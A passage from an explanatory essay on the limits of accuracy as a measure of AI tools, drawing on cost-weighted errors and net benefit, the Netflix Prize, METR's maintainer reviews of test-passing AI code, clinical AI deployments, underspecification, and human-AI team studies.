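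Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by people's answers, picking the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty that each person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Such a feed may be bad for public debate, but the labels aren't necessarily wrong, since some people could want exactly this feed after careful thought.

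Behaviour can also reveal things people leave out of their answers or don't yet know. Someone might say in a survey that they would never share their location, then use a map app for a month and decide sharing it is worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective side's preferences as the real ones, but a person who enjoys an evening of silly videos need not accept that the enjoyment was a mistake.

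Some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of what people want than others. Following an account or reposting something is fairly deliberate, and in the X study both fitted people's stated values much better than replying did. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many had chosen to go there, although researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations were leading them. A hurried tap on a permission dialogue is much weaker evidence of what someone wants.

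Platforms can use both kinds of data. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. For a stored dataset, developers can estimate the label error by taking a random sample of requests, telling the users what each app does with the data, and letting them decide again without time pressure. The explanation has to be neutral, or the new answers will reflect persuasion, as may have happened in the GPT-4o study. If users change 20 answers in 100, a model with 95% accuracy on the original labels has learned most of the mistakes in those labels.

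## When the score weighs errors differently from the user

Even when the labels are correct, accuracy can be a poor guide to a tool's value because it weights all errors equally and users usually don't. If a privacy assistant wrongly allows a request, an app gets data that the user would have withheld and can seldom get back. A wrong denial blocks something the user wanted, such as a map's access to their location, but the user can often fix it in a few seconds.

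Suppose two AI tools each decide the same 1,000 requests for a user who, on reflection, would allow 600 and deny 400. Tool A wrongly allows 60 and wrongly denies 40, so its accuracy is 90%. Tool B wrongly allows 20 and wrongly denies 120, so its accuracy is 86%. If each wrong approval does the user 10 units of harm and each wrong denial does 1, A's errors do 60 × 10 + 40 × 1 = 640 units of harm. B's do 20 × 10 + 120 × 1 = 320, half as much.

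The general formula is:

- Expected cost per decision = (share of wrong allows × cost of a wrong allow) + (share of wrong denials × cost of a wrong denial)

If a wrong allow and a wrong denial are equally bad, the most accurate tool does the least harm. The formula also gives the point at which the choice between two tools changes. A makes 40 more wrong allows than B, and B makes 80 more wrong denials than A, so B is better for anyone who thinks a wrong allow is more than twice as bad as a wrong denial.

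Researchers still rely heavily on accuracy. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. For tools that make yes-or-no predictions, accuracy was the most common score at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness in computing. AUC was more common than accuracy at the third conference, which covers health.

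### Net benefit

The best cut-off also depends on how bad each error is. If the assistant estimates a probability *p* that the user wants to allow a request, allowing it has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*) and denying it has an expected loss of *p*. Allowing has the lower expected loss only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only when both errors are equally bad. This assumes that the estimates are calibrated, meaning that users would allow about 90% of the requests that score 0.9.

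Doctors often reason in the other direction, from a cut-off to the error weights it implies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would carry out at most ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. This doctor recommends a biopsy when the risk is at least 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

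Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, uses these odds to calculate a tool's net benefit:

- Net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which the person would act. *TP* is the number of true positives, such as cancers that the tool flags, and *FP* is the number of false positives, such as healthy patients it flags. With a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer. Analysts compare the tool with two policies, acting in every case and acting in none, and a tool that doesn't beat both is not worth using.

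For the privacy assistant, a correct "allow" is a true positive and a wrong "allow" is a false positive. The threshold is 10/11, which means odds of 10 to 1.

| | Accuracy | Correct allows | Wrong allows | Wrong denials | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% | 560 | 60 | 40 | 640 | −0.04 |
| Tool B | 86% | 480 | 20 | 120 | 320 | 0.28 |
| Always deny | 40% | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
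| Always allow | 60% | 600 | 400 | 0 | 4,000 | −3.40 |

Tool A has the highest accuracy in the table, but this user would do better to deny every request than to install it.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. This estimate helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a 10% cut-off, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones.

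ADNEX's accuracy was 79%, while a policy of advanced surgery for everyone would score 49%. The difference in net benefit is much smaller, at 0.44 against 0.43. It is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 an unnecessary advanced operation without missing a cancer. That is well worth having, but it can't be calculated from the 30-point difference in accuracy.

ADNEX also underestimated the risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the estimates, the model detected more cancers but gave more false alarms. Its accuracy at the 10% cut-off fell but its net benefit did not, so a team that selected on accuracy would have kept the uncorrected version.

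A high AUC does not show that a tool is useful. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking of patients stays the same. A patient with a 40% risk of cancer would then hear that it was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy.

A tool can have well-calibrated estimates and a respectable AUC and still be useless. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, cite a comparison of two models for men whose blood tests suggested possible prostate cancer. The models had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61, and the one with the higher AUC was less well calibrated. Neither had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would want to wait until their risk was that high. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value is enough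 to show that a model is useful, but they still recommend reporting AUC as a measure of how well a model ranks cases.

### Qualities that accuracy omits

Even a score with the right weights covers only the errors that the test records. People who use recommender systems, which suggest things like films or articles, want novelty and variety as well as accuracy. McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued in *Being accurate is not enough* that the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful, and that a focus on accuracy had held the field back. Their arguments were informal, but a small example supports them.

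Suppose a service suggests five films each evening to someone who wants a comedy on 60% of evenings and a thriller on the other 40%. If it suggests five comedies, 60% of its suggestions suit the viewer on average. If it suggests three comedies and two thrillers, only 52% do (0.6 × 3/5 + 0.4 × 2/5). But the mixed list always includes something suitable, while the five comedies leave the viewer with nothing suitable on 40% of evenings.

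*Online and Offline Evaluations of Collaborative Filtering and Content Based Recommender Systems* (Elahi and Zirak, 2024) describes a recommender system that serves about 70 Iranian websites. One setting controls how closely its suggestions follow the pages a person has already viewed. Raising it increased the hit rate, the share of users whose suggestions included at least one page that the researchers had held back from the user's viewing history. But when the setting was very high, the suggestions became almost identical to what people had already seen. The system also filters out near-duplicates, such as several reports of the same news story, even though these are the closest matches to the page the person is reading.

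The system must also be fast enough to handle roughly 300 requests a second, so on most sites it uses an approximate search for the most similar pages instead of a slower, exact one.

Bao, in the essay *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), adds that accuracy doesn't measure whether a tool reports its uncertainty, helps the user learn or lets the user steer it. Qualities like these can also change how much harm an error does. If tool A explained its decisions clearly enough for the user to catch and reverse half of its wrong allows before any data left the phone, the weighted total of its errors would fall from 640 to 340, while its measured accuracy would stay at 90%.

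### The Netflix Prize

The best-known contest over a recommender's accuracy began on 2 October 2006. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), Netflix released a large set of customers' film ratings that day and offered a million-dollar prize. To win, contestants had to predict ratings with an error at least 10% lower than that of Cinematch, the company's own system.

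The contest scored entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The target was a 10% improvement, from an RMSE of about 0.95 stars to about 0.86 on a five-star scale. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account, reports an improvement of more than 8.5% in the first 18 months. The rest took until 2009, when a team that included statisticians from AT&T Labs passed 10% by blending hundreds of models.

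RMSE squares each error, so a two-star error counts four times as much as a one-star error, whether or not it changes what the customer sees. If the system predicts 1.5 stars for a film that a customer would give 2.5, it still correctly leaves the film out of its suggestions. If it predicts 3.5 for a film the customer would give 4.5, the customer may miss a favourite. Both errors add the same amount to the score. In the preface to a 2012 workshop, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, some of whom worked at Netflix and LinkedIn, argued that a test should measure how good the selection is, because users receive lists of items rather than predicted ratings.

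Netflix never used the full winning blend. FlowingData's *Why $1M Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained in *Netflix Recommendations*, on the company's blog, that Netflix had also moved from posting DVDs to streaming since 2006, and that customers used the service differently.

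Netflix did use some of the contest's results. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm* quotes the company as saying that it adopted two algorithms from the competition, after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million. Together they had an RMSE of 0.88, achieving about three-quarters of the improvement that the prize required. Netflix turned down the last part of the gain, which needed hundreds of models. Those final improvements in the score were worth little to the company, but its account gives no sign that the winning blend would have served customers worse.

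### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same code can get both an automatic score and a verdict from the people who would have to use it. Benchmarks for AI coding tools usually run the new code against tests, short programs that check whether it behaves correctly. A project's maintainers also want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, has compared the two standards twice.

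In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project as it stood, though four had passed all the tests. METR estimated that fixing these four would take a person another 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had taken to do such tasks from scratch.

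The reviewers in that study were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) corrected both weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The pull requests were written by five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

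The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI models' changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

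The test score also hid differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing changes (61 and 60), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject other valid ones. This seems to have been a small problem in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at 31 changes across 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one task.

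METR also found that approval rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence of Goodhart's law, because the difference largely disappears when METR includes only the models that were the best available at their release. The gap in percentage points can also grow without the link between test scores and approval weakening. If maintainers always approved half of the passing changes, a rise in the test score from 40% to 70% would widen the gap from 20 points to 35.

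The models in these results are now more than a year old, and each had a single attempt with no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. Large shared projects also have unusually high standards. Someone who needs a script to rename some files once may care only that it works, so the test score could be quite a good guide for them.

### Groups that an average hides

An overall score can be high even if a tool serves some of its users badly. If an assistant is right 92% of the time for 900 users and 40% of the time for another 100, its average accuracy is 86.8%, which is higher than that of an assistant that is right 85% of the time for everyone. *Netflix winners losers* (2007) made a similar complaint during the Netflix contest, that a single error figure gives no information about how widely the errors are spread.

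The risk is greatest for people whose preferences are rare. Two people in the Carnegie Mellon training data had the very restrictive profile, and an assistant could have failed them both on every request while losing little accuracy.

The problem remains if developers average the harm from errors instead of the number of errors. Suppose that for nine users in ten a wrong allow is as bad as a wrong denial, and for the tenth, perhaps someone hiding from a violent former partner, it is ten times worse. Tool A's errors do 100 units of harm to each of the nine and 640 to the tenth, an average of 154. Tool B's do 140 and 320, an average of 158. A has the slightly lower average, but it does twice as much harm as B to the person with the most to lose. A developer who looked at the two groups separately could give each the tool, or just the cut-off, that suits it.

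Breaking down a result by project can also show that a trend isn't general. In METR's second study, maintainers' approval fell short of the test scores in all three projects, including by 18 points in scikit-learn and 23 in Sphinx. The gap grew over time in Sphinx but showed no clear trend in scikit-learn.

### Scores that reflect users' costs

Developers can fix part of the problem by publishing how many errors of each kind a tool makes for each main group of users. Anyone who knows how bad each kind of error is for them can then work out which tool is best for them. For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a plot of predicted against actual risks, the net benefit over a range of thresholds, and the spread of predictions for people with and without the condition.

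A benchmark's score can also account for some errors being worse than others. For FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from June 2026, maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects, as Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each submission gets points on a weighted list of criteria, but one that fails any "blocker" criterion gets zero, however well it does on the others.

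Calculating net benefit over a range of thresholds helps when people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means counting a failure to operate fully on a malignant tumour as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, and a 40% threshold means counting it as one and a half times as bad. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either simple policy over the whole range, so the clinicians did not have to settle their disagreement before using it. If the best choice had changed within the range, they would have needed to know which patients had which preferences.

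Flores and colleagues propose a single score that averages a tool's cost over the plausible range. This would make it easier to compare many models, but *The continuous net benefit* (2024) argues that adding up net benefit across thresholds is valid only if a true positive is worth the same to everyone. Patients who set different thresholds may well also value a true positive differently.

All of these remedies require someone to know roughly how bad errors are for the users. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that in most applications the gains and losses are unknown and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply that a person who can't say whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use the prediction to decide anything, so anyone who does act on it must already have a threshold in mind.

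The reply works well for a doctor and patient discussing a biopsy. It works less well for a privacy assistant, whose developer has to choose a cut-off for thousands of strangers. The developer could try to infer from past choices how bad each kind of error is for them, but choices made in a hurry are as poor a guide to that as they are to preferences. Asking people directly has limits too, because someone who doesn't know what a data broker does with location records can't say whether wrongly allowing access is twice or fifty times as bad as wrongly denying it.

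## When the test leaves out the setting and the person

Sound labels and sensible error weights make a score more meaningful, but a stored example still differs from real use. It comes from a particular setting, with its own equipment and routines, and nobody has to describe a problem to the tool or decide what to do with the answer. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) traces this concern in medicine back to the 1980s. Researchers came to agree that an evaluation should cover a system's correctness, which is all a dataset score measures, as well as its usefulness in clinical work and its effects on care and patients.

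### An eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, is well suited to dataset validation because its signs are visible in photographs of the eye. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use it as an example of a well-founded label, but warn that a tool which detects the disease in photographs still needs testing in the clinics that will rely on it.

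Google built a tool that identified diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the eye with more than 90% accuracy. It could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while patients in Thailand sometimes waited ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. One of the laboratory tests, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to read.

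Beede, Baylor and colleagues then studied the tool in 11 Thai clinics, watching and interviewing nurses over eight months (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The tool was designed to reject unclear images, and it rejected more than a fifth of those the nurses took, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the study.

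Rejecting a blurred image is sensible because a guess could miss the disease. But patients whose images the tool rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when the tool rejected images in which they could see no sign of disease. The tool also had to upload each image, so slow internet connections caused queues. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

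The laboratory accuracy figure can leave out the images a tool rejects. If a tool rejects 20 images in 100 and reads 90% of the others correctly, it gives a correct reading for only 72 of the 100, though its accuracy on gradable images is still 90%.

The nurses also saw benefits. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede reports that the tool let them identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. In response to what it saw, Google's team changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image together with the patient's records, and the clinic no longer referred every such patient automatically.

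The tool itself read the images well. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, it was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study does not show how patients would fare if clinics relied on the tool alone. But it suggests that the clinics' main problems were with photography, referrals and internet connections, which the laboratory test had not covered.

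### A sepsis alarm and its successor

The Epic Sepsis Model's predictions were worse in use than its developer had reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high.

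*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5, and was substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only about one in eight of whom had sepsis.

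Part of the discrepancy came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

The model also used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor had noticed the problem first. This counts as a successful prediction on a stored dataset, even though it tells a doctor on the ward nothing new. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the Michigan study, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

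Epic released a second version in 2022 that dealt with these criticisms and that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
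| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second row uses a cut-off that catches 60% of the sepsis cases at each site. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the developer's figures were about right. The new version also did better than the old one at every site.

Some of the original difficulty remains. The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's. The model also can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients were 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

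Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether the alerts save lives. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Apart from differences between the test data and the place of use, such surprises can arise when several models fit the data equally well but only some of them would work elsewhere. Suppose every torch app in a privacy assistant's dataset comes from the same company, which makes nothing else, and users deny all of these apps access to their location. One model learns to deny torch apps and another learns to deny that company's apps, so they get the same score. When a second company releases a torch app, the two models give opposite advice.

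D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The developer gets one of them more or less by chance.

The researchers demonstrated this by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the model's starting values. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation (how far copies typically were from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy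 on the pixelated ones.

They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy. The copies had similar AUCs on the standard test, but differed more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The match between predicted and actual risk was nearly the same for two of the copies on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could get a better or worse tool depending on the random number used in training.

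The problem also appeared in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The versions' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but they varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

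In an underspecified task, a model that works well elsewhere may score just as high as the others. The developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to get that model, but needs something other than accuracy to recognise it. Underspecification therefore differs from a flaw that every model learns from the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of such a flaw in a skin cancer model that relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious spots. The ink helped to predict the labels, so a model that ignored it would have scored lower.

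D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests", such as testing on images from other cameras or scoring results separately for people with different skin types. These help only with differences the developer thinks to test. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests a more general check, in which developers train a series of models that must rely on different features and count how many fit the data. If many do, a good test score reveals little about which features a model relies on.

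The models in these experiments are old and small by today's standards. Larger models trained on more data usually cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger image model. Its copies had the same small spread on ordinary photographs (0.1 points) but a spread of 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. Even if models perform better on average, two with equal scores may not be interchangeable.

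### Medical advice for the public

Even a tool that works in every setting can fail if people can't get the right answer out of it. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten. One described a young man with a sudden severe headache. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked, such as a search engine.

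| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than the control group on either measure. On the first measure, their results were about 60 percentage points below what the models could do.

The conversations show where the loss occurred. Participants often left out details the model needed, partly because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models sometimes misunderstood what participants wrote or gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and received opposite recommendations. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, it often listed wrong ones too, and participants frequently left the relevant one out of their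 final answer.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Exam questions on related medical topics did not, since a model could answer them well and still be of little help to participants. Simulated patients, which were language models playing the participants, did not either, because they did better than real people and did not reproduce the pattern of human failures.

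These results may not carry over to real patients using current models. The participants were acting out a scenario, whereas someone who is really ill can notice new symptoms and has a stronger reason to persist. The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. More medical knowledge alone would probably not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already named them almost perfectly when given all the facts. A model that prompted users for missing facts and gave one clear recommendation might help much more.

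Some newer tests use conversations, but without human participants. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5, talk to simulated patients, and used other models to grade them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examines how much a test's format affects how well health chatbots seem to judge the urgency of a case, and it also had no human participants. Such tests can reveal faults in a model's side of the conversation but, given the Oxford results, a good score on them is weak evidence that real patients will do well.

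*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests why people may struggle to pick out the best advice. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions like those a patient might ask. The doctors saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this only suggests that a fuller answer may score higher on a test of medical accuracy but be less useful to the patient, which the test wouldn't detect.

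### People and AI deciding together

The effect of adding a person varies widely between tasks. In one set of experiments, people used an AI system to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. The system was right 73% of the time on both tasks, and the interface was the same.

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird identification | 73% | 81% | 90% |

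*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses this example to explain the results of a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The analysis covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The results varied widely, so neither average is a reliable guide to a particular tool.

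When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the bird task, people could often tell when the AI was wrong, but in the review task, they overrode it too often when it was right, or accepted its mistakes.

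The hotel-review tool's success depends on what would happen without it. A website that could let the AI decide would lose four percentage points of accuracy by involving people, but a traveller who would otherwise judge the reviews unaided gains 14, compared with nine in the bird task. For many decisions, including those about privacy or medical treatment, people may reasonably want the last word even if that makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. The comparison with people alone is then more relevant, and its average result is encouraging.

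The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). For tasks such as writing or making images, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but too uncertain to rule out no effect. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person had the final choice. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, an approach Vaccaro and colleagues consider promising.

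Showing how confident the AI was and explaining its answers, two common remedies, made no significant difference. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which people answered difficult medical questions with a language model's help. They were right 65.7% of the time without any information about the model's uncertainty and between 61.7% and 64.8% with three different displays of it, but the differences were not significant. One possible reason is that language models are often overconfident, so a display of their confidence may not help people find the errors.

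The user's training can matter a lot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. The result was very different from that of the Oxford experiment, perhaps because medical students know which findings to mention and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits.

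However, training doesn't ensure that people act on good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in Kenya. About half, chosen at random, had a language-model assistant that commented automatically as they wrote their notes.

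Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant gave its most serious type of warning. They judged 91.8% of its advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28.4% of cases.

Among the 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the assistant's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A modest benefit is therefore possible, and the experts found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had the assistant. But someone who had seen only the ratings of the assistant's advice would probably have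 expected a larger effect on patients.

Nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed predate today's models, which do better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, people using an AI will more often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. A rising dataset score would then overstate what users gain, unless they also get better at knowing when to rely on the tool.

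### When a more accurate update makes things worse

People learn when to rely on a tool by using it, and an update can make what they have learned wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions about those patients.

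Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. For each object, the worker could accept the AI's recommendation or pay for a perfect answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and a wrong one lost 16 cents. The perfect answer cost as much as it earned. The AI was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong.

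Suppose there are 100 objects and the AI is wrong about the 20 blue squares. A worker who has learned this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 85%. If its 15 errors are all among the blue squares, the worker's habits still work. If they are all among the other 80 objects, the worker accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents.

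| | AI's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Update with no new errors | 85% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Update with 15 new errors | 85% | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either update, once the worker has learned the new pattern | 85% | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

Each new error among the trusted objects costs the worker 20 cents, because they lose 16 cents instead of earning 4. Even one such error leaves the worker worse off than before, until they learn to avoid it.

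In the game, workers judged 150 objects, and the AI was updated after the first 75. Workers whose AI made new kinds of errors did worse than they would have without the update, even though the AI was now more accurate. Those whose update introduced no new errors did better. The damage from new errors was greatest just after the update and shrank as the workers adjusted.

The game was artificial, and it may understate the problem because the workers saw their earnings after every object and soon noticed that something had changed. A user of a privacy assistant seldom finds out what happened to a piece of data. If an update makes the assistant worse at handling location requests, the user may keep trusting it with them indefinitely.

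Ordinary retraining can produce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then trained replacements on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, the AUC of one type of model rose from 0.68 to 0.77. But the replacement was right on only 40% of the cases the old model had got right, a share they call the compatibility score.

Developers can raise compatibility by adding a penalty during training for errors that the old model didn't make. In these experiments, a moderate penalty reduced predictive performance only a little, while a severe one could reduce it a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, since a new error does the most harm to someone who relied on the old answer. Developers can calculate the basic compatibility score without users, from the same stored examples as accuracy, by comparing the two versions'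 answers case by case instead of comparing only their totals.

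## What happens when developers select and train for the score

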